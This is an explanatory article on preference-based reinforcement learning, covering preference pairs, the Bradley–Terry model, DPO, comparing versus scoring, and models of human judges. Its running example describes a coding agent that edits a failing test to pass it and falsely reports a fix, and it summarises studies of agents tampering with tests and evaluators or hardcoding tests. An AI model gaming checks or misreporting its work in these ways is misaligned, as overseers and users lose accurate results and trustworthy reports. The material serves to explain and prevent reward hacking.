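# Learning from pairwise comparisons of agents' actions and trajectories

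## How agents are trained and what a preference pair is

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. The agent may be a robot arm, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. It acts, sees what happened, and acts again. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule that awards points for behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The preference-based version doesn't need that rule. Instead, a judge picks the better of two behaviours. The judge may be a person, another model or an automatic check. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes this feedback as relative, whereas a reward is absolute.

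### A program with a failing test

Suppose a language-model agent has to repair a small date library. The library treats every fourth year as a leap year, so it returns 29 days for February 1900. The correct number is 28, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. One of the project's tests checks for 28 and fails.

Two attempts to fix the bug take five actions each. In both, the agent first runs the tests, sees the failure, and opens the test file. In Run A it then opens the library's source file, adds the missing rule for century years, and reruns the tests, which all pass. In Run B it then changes the 28 in the test to 29, reruns the tests, which all pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug.

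A *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses what to do, here the contents of the project plus everything the agent has read so far. An *action* is one thing the agent does, such as opening a file. After each action, the environment (here, the computer) returns a new state. The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Here the policy is the language model itself. Once the test file is open, the model might give a 60% chance to opening the source file, 5% to editing the test, and the rest to other actions. Training changes those percentages. Because the agent's actions are drawn from these probabilities, the same agent can produce Run A on one attempt and Run B on the next.

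A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, a sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), so Run A and Run B are two trajectories. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the two actions in which Run A opens the source file and corrects it. For robots, a segment is often a video clip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed judges clips of one to two seconds.

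A *reward* is a number r(s, a) that the agent receives for taking an action in a state, and the *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory or segment:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent earns 1 at its last action if all the project's tests pass, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, both runs have a return of 1. In both runs the reward arrives four steps after the start, so with γ = 0.9 their returns are still equal, at 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

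Training rarely starts from nothing. A language model can already read and write code, and its developers want to change how it acts without wrecking that. Many methods therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the *reference policy* π_ref, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge is the *KL penalty*, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in a given state is

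$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

In a simplified example, only two actions are possible once the test file is open, and the reference policy opens the source file 90% of the time and edits the test 10% of the time. A trained policy that has shifted to 99% and 1% has a divergence of 0.07, while one that has shifted to 50% and 50% has a divergence of 0.51. For the 50% policy, the penalty subtracted from the reward is about 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.51 at β = 1, so a higher β pulls the policy more strongly towards the reference. Training then maximizes the expected return minus this penalty. The penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference, so if the reference policy already edits tests half the time, staying close to it preserves that behavior.

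### Why the reward is hard to write

A reward for passing tests gives Run A and Run B the same reward. Grading the agent with tests it never sees can fix this, and developers usually build such training tasks this way. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), they take a real bug report from a public code repository, restore the code to its state before the fix, and run hidden tests on the agent's submission. Those tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. If the grader uses its own copy of the date test, Run B gets no reward.

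An agent can still cheat by writing special cases for the inputs it expects in the tests, or by making the program exit early with a code that signals success. *SpecBench* (2026) reports agents that stored the visible tests in a lookup table and skipped the real implementation. It measures the problem as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out ones, which should be zero when the software works.

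In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed training attempts by one of its own coding models, in an environment the team had already hardened against obvious leaks. The model tampered with tests in 3.69% of attempts and with the evaluation machinery in 8.25%. Altering tests did not seem to help. Those attempts succeeded 47.29% of the time, against 59.99% for the model overall, though this may only mean that agents alter tests when they are stuck. Even in this hardened environment, the model sometimes retrieved a finished solution from somewhere, and those attempts succeeded 72.34% of the time.

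Subtracting points for editing a test would require someone to decide how many, and the rule would need an exception for tests that are wrong. The Qwen Team, for example, found training tasks whose tests counted an answer as correct only if it reproduced a typing error. An agent that corrected such a test would deserve credit. When the exception applies depends on what the project's owners intended.

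The same difficulty also arises outside software. Wirth and colleagues mention trade-offs between aims whose relative weights nobody knows, and outcomes so bad that they seem to need an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, cite a medical study that scored the death of a patient at −60. It is hard to justify choosing −60 over −80, yet the treatment the agent learns may depend on the choice.

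Rewards can still be useful despite these problems. The Qwen Team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that reads the agent's trajectory. Across three benchmark sets, the share of tasks that the agent "resolved" by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it resolved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor helps because it checks how the agent got its result as well as the final files. A judge comparing two runs can also check both, and doesn't have to give either run a score.

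### Three kinds of preference pair

A *preference pair* consists of two behaviours and a label for the one the judge preferred. A ≻ B means that the judge preferred A, but not by how much. Most programmers who read Run A and Run B would say at once that A is better, but few could say by how many points.

The two behaviours in a preference pair can be actions taken from the same state. Once both runs have opened the test file, they are in the same state, and the judge compares opening the source file next with changing 28 to 29 in the test. The state has to be the same because how good an action is depends on the state. If the test were faulty, editing it could be the better action.

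The judge can also compare two segments, such as Run A opening and correcting the source file with Run B changing the test and rerunning it. The segments need not start from the same state. Christiano and colleagues generally used segments that started from different states, because their method does not assume that anyone can reset the environment to a chosen point.

The judge can also compare two whole trajectories, all of Run A against all of Run B, including the false report at the end of B. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the most common type. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) instead compares options at each state the learner visits, and contrasts this with the many methods that compare trajectories or segments. The distinction between these types depends partly on how one defines a step. An action pair is formally a pair of trajectories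 one step long, and for a chatbot that answers in a single turn, the prompt is the state and the entire answer can count as one action.

A judge may not prefer either of two behaviours, because they seem equally good or because the judge cannot compare them. Christiano and colleagues kept the ties, splitting the label evenly between the two behaviours, and discarded the pairs that their judges could not compare.

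### The Bradley–Terry model

Judges disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. To learn from labels like these, most methods assume that every behaviour has a hidden score, here u, and that the judge picks the higher-scoring behaviour more reliably as the scores move apart. The Bradley–Terry model makes that assumption exact:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

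The expression on the right is the logistic function of the score gap. If Run A scores 1 higher than Run B, then e⁻¹ is about 0.37, and the chance that the judge prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% with a gap of 2, and more than 99% with a gap of 5. Training uses the same formula to estimate scores from choices. If 73 judges in 100 choose Run A, the best estimate of the gap is about 1. When the behaviours are segments, Christiano and colleagues take u to be the sum of rewards over the segment, without discounting.

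Only the difference in scores enters the formula. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same 73% as scores of 103 and 102, or of −4 and −5. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies on the scale, so a high score is no evidence that a behaviour is good. If the agent deleted the entire test suite in a Run C, judges who preferred B to C would push B's score above C's, but B would still be a bad run. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by shifting their learned rewards to average zero before training on them.

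The size of the gaps between scores does affect the predictions. Doubling every score would raise a predicted probability of 73% to 88%, and with enough comparisons we can tell from the recorded choices which figure fits.

Gaps also add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the model predicts that a judge would prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if no judge has compared them. In terms of odds, each gap of 1 is 2.7 to 1, and multiplying the two gives 7.4 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount a proof from 1955 that this rule for multiplying odds alone implies the whole model. The rule is very convenient, but it is also a strong assumption about judges, since it rules out a judge who reliably prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

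### From handwriting to neural networks

The mathematics comes from psychology and chess. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities that can't be measured physically, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. A person who judges the same pair twice may answer differently, so he used the proportion of times one sample beats another to calculate the distance between them on a scale. Thurstone's scale uses the bell curve, while the Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two usually give very similar results. Ernst Zermelo had developed the logistic version by 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

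Around 2011 two groups brought comparisons into reinforcement learning. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, a robot demonstrates a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against others, and the program estimates the return from those rankings and uses the estimate to build new candidates. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, began a parallel line of work on learning to rank actions instead of policies. *APRIL*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), gave the example of swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour but can often rank what the robots do. The early problems were small. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO) for language models.

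The 2017 and 2023 papers use preference pairs to train agents in different ways. Christiano and colleagues fit a *reward model*, a network that gives behaviour a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well. DPO trains the policy directly. It makes preferred behaviour more likely relative to the behaviour the judge rejected, and measures both changes against the reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with much simpler and more stable training, because it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning stage. Wirth and colleagues describe an earlier direct method, from 2012, that infers a distribution over policies from comparisons. They also note that learning a score first lets the program evaluate new trajectories without going back to the judge, at the risk of inheriting any errors in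 the score.

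## When comparing two behaviours is easier than scoring them

Reward models and DPO both need preference pairs, and the usual reason for collecting pairs is that comparing is easier than scoring. A judge who says that Run A is better than Run B makes an *ordinal* judgement, which puts the two runs in order. A judge who gives Run A 8 out of 10 makes a *cardinal* judgement, which puts it on a scale. "Easier" can mean several things, and the case for comparisons needs all of them:

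1. Judges compare two behaviours faster than they score them.
2. Judges make smaller errors when they compare.
3. A comparison leaves out how far apart the behaviours are, but the smaller errors more than make up for this.
4. So an agent learns more from an hour of comparing than from an hour of scoring.

A judge can compare two runs quickly but inaccurately, for example by always picking the shorter one. Even an accurate comparison may tell us little that we didn't already know. If ninety-nine judges have already said that repairing the library is better than editing the test, a hundredth who agrees is probably right too, but adds almost no information.

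### Seven tasks

The first two premises are claims about people. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), two versions of the same study, tested them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers. Five tasks were about perception or knowledge and had correct answers, such as estimating what fraction of a box a circle fills or how far apart two American cities are. The other two asked for an opinion, such as how good an advertising tagline is. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to pick the item with the larger number from each pair.

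To put the two groups on the same footing, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons. If a worker guessed that one person was 30 and the next was 40, that counted as saying that the second was older. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and image search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. These are the 2015 figures:

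| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scores turned into comparisons | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
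| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in every task, taking between 44% and 73% as long as scoring. But according to the 2014 version, the comparers got the same questions arranged in pairs. If each question appeared in just one pair, they gave half as many answers as the scorers. For the ten photographs, that would mean five comparisons at about six seconds each, against ten age estimates at seven seconds each. So judges get through a set of items faster by comparing, but it's much less clear that a single comparison takes less time than a single score.

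Comparing had a much lower error rate than scoring for circles and piano notes, a slightly lower one for four other tasks, and a slightly higher one for taglines. The two tasks without a correct answer are the most similar to judging how an agent behaved. Comparing lowered the error rate by four points in one of them and raised it by two in the other. Some figures also changed a lot between versions. The error rate for scoring distances was 46% in 2014 and 20% in 2015, which reduced one of the largest gaps in the first version to three points. The second premise is therefore doubtful when judges are giving opinions.

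A person can see which of two side-by-side circles is larger without having any idea what fraction of the box either one fills. People therefore don't have to compare by forming two scores in their heads and subtracting. If they did, the two error columns would match. A comparison calculated from two scores can't contain more information than the scores, because no calculation on a set of data can add information to it (the data-processing inequality). But that limit doesn't apply to comparisons people make directly.

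### How many judgements it takes

We can calculate when smaller errors make up for the missing information. Suppose Run A is truly better than Run B by 0.5 on some scale. In Thurstone's model, a judge who compares them perceives this gap plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reports only which run seemed better. The judge picks Run A whenever the error is above −0.5, which happens with probability p = 0.69.

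One comparison is therefore not worth much, but a majority vote is. The number of votes needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time is approximately

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-\tfrac{1}{2}}\right)^{2} \approx 16$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the centre that leaves 5% of a bell curve beyond it. Counting exactly, 15 votes give 94% and 17 give 95%.

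Now suppose that judges score each run separately, with an error of standard deviation σ in each score. Subtracting one score from another combines two errors, so the difference has a standard deviation of σ√2. Averaging over n pairs of scores divides that by √n, and reaching 95% takes

$$n \approx 2\sigma^{2}\left(\frac{1.645}{0.5}\right)^{2}$$

With σ = 2, this comes to 87 pairs of scores, or 174 separate scores, against 16 comparisons. With σ = 0.5, it comes to 6 pairs, so scoring takes less effort. The two methods need the same number of pairs when σ is about 0.85. If each score takes as much effort as a whole comparison, the methods take equal effort when σ is about 0.6.

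The data-processing argument also applies to this example. If we keep only which score in each pair was higher, using the judges whose scores have a noise of 2, each pair gives the right answer 57% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 135 pairs instead of 87. Discarding the size of the gap therefore increases the number of judgements needed by about half. Direct comparisons do better because their noise is 1, while the difference between two of these scores has a noise of 2.8.

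All of this assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If the confident report at the end of Run B misleads every judge, 1,600 votes will give the same wrong answer as 16, and the same is true of scores.

### What the choice depends on

Trainers usually have many runs to judge, and the answer could in principle have changed with the number of runs or the size of the budget. Shah and colleagues proved that it doesn't. Suppose n judgements are spread evenly over d items. Let σ_c be the noise in a score and σ the noise in a comparison. For the best method of estimation, facing the hardest set of true qualities, the average squared error per item is

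$$\text{scores: } \sigma_c^{2}\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } b_\ell\,\sigma^{2}\,\frac{d}{n} \text{ and } b_u\,\sigma^{2}\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Each item gets n/d scores, and averaging them divides the variance by n/d. The error from comparisons follows the same pattern once there are enough of them. Doubling the number of judgements halves both errors and doubling the number of items doubles both, so which error is smaller doesn't depend on n or d.

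The remaining factors are the two noise levels and a bound B on how far the true qualities can lie from their average, which enters through b_ℓ and b_u. The bound matters because comparisons stop revealing the size of a gap once it is large. If Run A beats Run B every time, we can't tell from the votes whether the gap is 5 or 8, but we can from scores. Shah and colleagues proved that if B is unlimited, so is the worst-case error from comparisons.

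The theorem is less help in choosing between comparisons and scores. With σ = 1 and B = 1, the constants in the 2014 version guarantee that comparisons are more accurate only if scores are about 100 times noisier. In the 2015 simulations, with the same σ and B, the error from comparisons was at most about nine times d/n per item, which would put the point where comparisons become more accurate at three times the noise or less. The 2014 version also gives more useful practical advice, which is to collect a few judgements of each kind on items whose answers are known, measure the noise, and then choose.

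The researchers also tried this on real data, the closest they came to testing the third premise. They drew five scorers and five comparers at random, estimated the quality of every item from each group, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a much smaller squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330), a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and about the same for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks. For distances, Kendall's tau was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random.

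Estimating the lengths of American journeys is a different task from training an agent. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues fitted reward functions to comparisons and, separately, to scores. Comparisons worked better for simulated robots but not consistently for Atari games.

### Judges with different scales

Besides random noise, scores can have systematic errors, because a judge's scale drifts or because two judges use different scales. Suppose Run A deserves a 6 and Run B a 5. If a strict judge who takes off one point scores Run A, and a lenient judge who adds one scores Run B, the recorded scores are 5 and 6, in the wrong order. The same can happen with one judge who is strict in the morning but lenient by the afternoon, after reading twenty bad runs.

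If one judge compares both runs at one sitting, any constant c that the judge adds to both scores cancels, because (6 + c) − (5 + c) is still 1. When judges score runs separately, an analyst can get some of the same benefit by subtracting each judge's average, provided each judge scores a good number of runs. That works badly when one judge was given better runs than the others, and it doesn't correct drift within a session. Neither method removes disagreement about what makes a run good. A judge who cares about tidy code and a judge who cares about speed may prefer different runs even if their scales match.

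In late 2009, the British assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt and the company TAG Developments tested pairwise comparison by asking 54 judges to assess 1,000 pieces of writing by primary school pupils. Each judge saw two pieces at a time and chose the better one instead of giving marks. A program calculated a score for every piece from these choices, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. It then paired pieces with similar estimated scores, because comparing an excellent piece with a terrible one wastes time.

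The scores had a reliability of 0.96 after 16 judgements of each piece, or about 8,000 comparisons. A reliability of 1 would mean that none of the spread in the scores came from noise. Later work reached 0.93 with about nine judgements of each piece, and at that number the method cost no more than having one examiner mark everything.

These figures may be too high. Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello later studied how adaptive pairing affects the reliability coefficient. If an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck, the program pairs it with other highly rated essays and never with the middling ones that would show where it belongs. The estimated scores can then be more spread out than the essays' actual quality, which inflates the coefficient. Reliable judges can still be judging the wrong thing, for instance if they all favour neat handwriting.

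### Bad runs, measured outcomes and long runs

A comparison doesn't show when both behaviours are unacceptable. The label that ranks Run B above Run C, which deleted the whole test suite, is the same as the label that ranks a good run above a mediocre one. Scores of 2 and 1 out of 10 would have shown that both runs were bad. The simplest remedy is to also ask whether either run is acceptable and to store the answer with the preference.

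Another option is to let judges say how strong their preference is. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual three labels (left, right or equal) with any number from 0 to 1, and report higher rewards on simulated walking robots. Their judge was simulated and read the true reward, so the results don't show whether people can give such numbers reliably. The simulated strengths are also odd, because the formula uses the winning segment's reward relative to all the segments so far and ignores how far behind the loser was. If rewards range from 0 to 100, a segment worth 90 that beats one worth 89 gets a near-certain 0.95, while a 20 that beats a 0 gets only 0.6. These labels therefore also score the winner, which may partly explain why they help.

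When a program can measure the outcome, scoring is usually better than comparing. A simulator can measure exactly how far a robot walked, so the score has almost no noise. Reducing 4.0 metres and 2.0 metres to "the first is better" discards the size of the difference and gains nothing. The exception is when the measurement misses something that matters, as the tests do with Run A and Run B. A trainer could then use the tests to reject runs that fail and ask for comparisons only among the runs that pass.

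Very long runs also weaken the case for comparisons, because reading takes up nearly all the judge's time. Suppose a judge takes 30 minutes to read a run, two more to score it, and ten seconds to say which of two runs was better after reading both. Scoring ten runs takes five hours and twenty minutes, while comparing them in five separate pairs takes just over five hours. This saves only about 6% of the time, and the comparisons don't show how the winner of one pair compares with the winner of another.

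A judge can rank all ten runs only if the comparisons connect them. The judge could compare every run with one common run, which takes nine comparisons and no extra reading if the judge remembers the common run well. Shah and colleagues found that this arrangement gives an error of the same order as comparing every possible pair. Comparing the first run with the second, the second with the third and so on is much less accurate when there are many items, because errors build up along the chain. But it is hard to remember a 500-step run accurately while reading nine others, and a judge who has forgotten the details may end up comparing two general impressions, which is close to scoring.

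### When the judge is a model

Language models now do much of this judging, and part of the argument for comparisons doesn't apply to them, because a model that starts each judgement afresh doesn't get tired or become more lenient over time. Its scores can have other faults, such as clustering in a narrow range. That problem was one motive for ArenaRL, a method that trains agents using tournaments between their own attempts.

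Pairwise comparisons can also be easier to bias than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) altered answers by adding features that appeal to a model judge but have nothing to do with quality. This flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts, but only about 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. One plausible reason is that a judge who has to choose between two about equally good answers will use any difference to decide, while a judge who scores them separately can give both the same score. Some of the gap may also come from using whole-number scores, which often stay the same when the judge's opinion shifts slightly.

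A comparison also has to show one behaviour first, and many models favour whichever behaviour appears in a particular position. The standard remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and average the answers. If a model gives Run A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 57.5%. A stricter version discards the pair when the two verdicts disagree. Both versions double the number of judgements, which reduces any time saved by comparing behaviours instead of scoring them.

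*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger swings also agreed less with experts, even after averaging over both orders. Averaging removes a constant lean towards one position, but a large swing may also be a sign that the model is poor at judging which proposal is better.

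TASTE also tested both comparing and scoring. It has 92 pairs drawn from 50 model-written proposals, with labels from experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time when it saw both proposals and 58% when it scored them one at a time. With less reasoning, the figures were 48% and 46%. Each figure is uncertain by around ten points either way, so a two-point difference is no evidence that comparing helped.

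The labels came from scores too. Ten researchers rated proposals from 1 to 5, where 1 was described as something a typical language model would write and 5 as the work of a full-time safety researcher. Baig and colleagues then took pairs that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while feeling strongly confident about both proposals. Although at least one expert found each of these pairs clear, other experts agreed with the labels only an estimated 77% of the time.

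Part of the remaining disagreement may come from researchers using the scoring scale differently. In many of the pairs behind the 77% figure, different researchers scored the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, but mismatched scales would produce a gap in this direction.

Before any filtering, agreement was 53%, barely above chance. Discussion raised it only among judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues reviewed recordings of the discussions and attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about what would work, 21% to different views of what matters in a proposal, and 17% to misreading the text. Asking for a comparison instead of a score would fix none of these. For example, an expert who doesn't know that a technique has already failed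 will overrate the proposal in either format.

The most worrying result for anyone training agents is the models' accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same prompt, which resemble two attempts at the same task. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs from different prompts, which seems to imply that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. The models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt improved their accuracy on the same-prompt pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but most preference pairs for agents compare two attempts at the same task.

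A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might well help both. General ability doesn't seem to be enough to do well on TASTE, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on it despite being at the frontier on general tests of agents.

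## What a choice between actions, segments or whole trajectories says about them

A judge who watches a two-second clip of a robot sees only a fraction of what the robot will do. The judge may pick the clip in which more has already gone right, or the clip after which more is likely to go right. The label records only which clip was picked, so a program that learns from it has to assume how the judge chose. The Bradley–Terry model leaves this assumption open, because it relates choices to hidden scores without specifying what the scores measure.

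Suppose an agent on a grid starts five steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it gets there. In one segment it takes three steps towards the goal, and in another it takes three steps away. Nearly everyone would pick the first segment, but the most widely used model of judges predicts that they are equally likely to pick either.

### Three models of the judge

That model scores a segment τ by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in it:

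$$u_{\text{partial}}(\tau) = \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Christiano and colleagues used this model in 2017, and most later work has followed them. Both grid segments contain three steps with a reward of −1 each, so both score −3, and the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by *regret*, the expected return an agent gives up by not acting optimally. Let V\*(s) be the expected return of acting optimally from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return of taking action a first and acting optimally after that. The difference A\* = Q\* − V\* is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. In the form that Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use to train policies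 directly, the model is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\tau_2)-\text{regret}(\tau_1))}}$$

With γ = 1, the best possible return from five steps from the goal is −5. A step towards the goal has a reward of −1 and leaves four more steps, for a total of −5, so its regret is 0. A step away also has a reward of −1 but leaves six more steps, for a total of −7, so its regret is 2. The first segment therefore has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 6, and the model predicts that a judge picks the first 99.8% of the time.

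The third model comes from Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a paper from August 2026. It adds to the rewards in the segment the future that the judge expects from this particular agent:

$$u_{\text{future}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-2}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat{Q}^{\pi}(s_{L-1},a_{L-1})$$

L is the number of steps in the segment, and π is the policy that produced it. The last term is the judge's estimate, which may be wrong, of the total reward from the final step onward if the agent keeps following π. If the agent usually needs twice as many steps as necessary, the first grid segment scores −3 − 4 = −7 and the second −3 − 16 = −19, so under this model too, the judge will almost certainly choose the first.

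The regret and expected-future models can disagree when an agent can't reliably carry out its best option. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two more steps over a narrow bridge or in six along a path. Each step has a reward of −1, but the robot falls off the bridge half the time, which ends the attempt with a return of −20. Two segments have the same start and the same reward so far, but one ends at the bridge and the other at the path. For an ideal robot, the bridge is better by 4. For this robot, the bridge returns −11 on average and the path −6, so the path is better by 5. A judge who picks the path still wants the robot to reach the goal, but a program that assumed the regret model would take the choice as evidence that the judge valued the path itself.

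None of this matters if the judge compares complete attempts under the right conditions. When an action always has the same result in the same state, and γ = 1, most terms in the regret formula cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[u_{\text{partial}}(\tau) + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

If both segments begin in the same state, the first term is the same for both. If both finish the task, the last term is zero because there is no more reward to collect. The comparison then depends only on the difference in partial return, and the expected-future model gives the same answer. Run A and Run B fit this description well, since both start from the same copy of the date library and both finish. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories because it simulates its judges by adding up rewards, which on short segments produces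 labels unlike people's.

When outcomes depend on chance, the partial return and regret models can disagree even about complete attempts. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 500 one time in a thousand loses 0.5 on average. An agent that buys the ticket and wins has a partial return of 499, far above the 0 of an agent that keeps its money. Its regret is still 0.5, because buying was a poor decision whatever the outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a further model, for judges who want to give credit for luck. This model, called the change in expected return, adds the value of the final state to the partial return and subtracts the value of the starting state.

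### How well the models fit people

Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on Mechanical Turk workers' choices. The workers learned a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid, earning $50 at its destination and losing $50 if it hits a sheep. Each step costs $1 or $2 depending on the road, and some squares hold a coin that adds $1 or a roadblock that subtracts $1. After driving the van themselves, the workers compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices by 50 people.

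Since the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted for every pair. They measured fit by the average negative log of the probability a model gave to the actual choice, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62, and regret scored 0.57. These scores are equivalent to giving the actual choices a probability of about 54% with partial return and 57% with regret. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because some workers answered "same", and no model can score below 0.69 on a tie.

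A second test examined whether people look beyond the rewards in the segment. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment in which the van's prospects improved more from its first position to its last, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is stronger evidence against partial return than the difference in fit, because a judge who only added up the rewards would ignore where the van ended up.

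Knox and colleagues then learned a reward function from the choices under each model and calculated the best policy for it. With training sets of about 180 choices or more, both models always gave a near-optimal policy. With sets of roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial return model, and without those pairs it did worse than driving at random.

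But the regret model is hard to apply in practice, because calculating regret requires finding the best behaviour under the current reward estimate, which changes with every training update. The researchers approximated it from a set of policies prepared in advance. This is feasible for a van on a grid of a hundred squares, but much harder for a language-model agent. Contrastive Preference Learning avoids the problem by training the policy without a reward function.

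Agents trained on the assumption that people judge by partial return often work well, even if people don't judge that way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The regret model has the same form as the partial-return model, with A\* in place of the reward. A program that fits a "reward" to choices based on regret will therefore learn an approximation of the optimal advantage. In the grid, it would learn that a step towards the goal is worth 0 and a step away is worth −2.

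An agent that maximizes these numbers heads straight for the goal, so the mistake does no harm here. It can also speed up training, because the agent learns at once whether a step was good, without working out its later consequences. Knox and colleagues proved that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The reward model used to train a chatbot can be interpreted as learning advantages instead of rewards. Developers commonly fit this model to comparisons of single replies, then train the chatbot to maximize the score of each reply without counting what later replies might earn. This is hard to justify in a long conversation if the score is a reward. An advantage, however, already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so picking the reply with the highest score is correct under that interpretation.

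### What comparisons can't reveal

The argument depends on the best action in each state having a learned score of exactly zero, and comparisons don't guarantee that. In the grid, suppose we add 2 to the reward for every step, so that each step gives +1 instead of −1. Every three-step segment's partial return rises by 6, so the differences between segments stay the same, and a judge who follows the partial-return model makes the same choices as before. But the best policy is now to stay away from the goal forever, because reaching it would stop the rewards.

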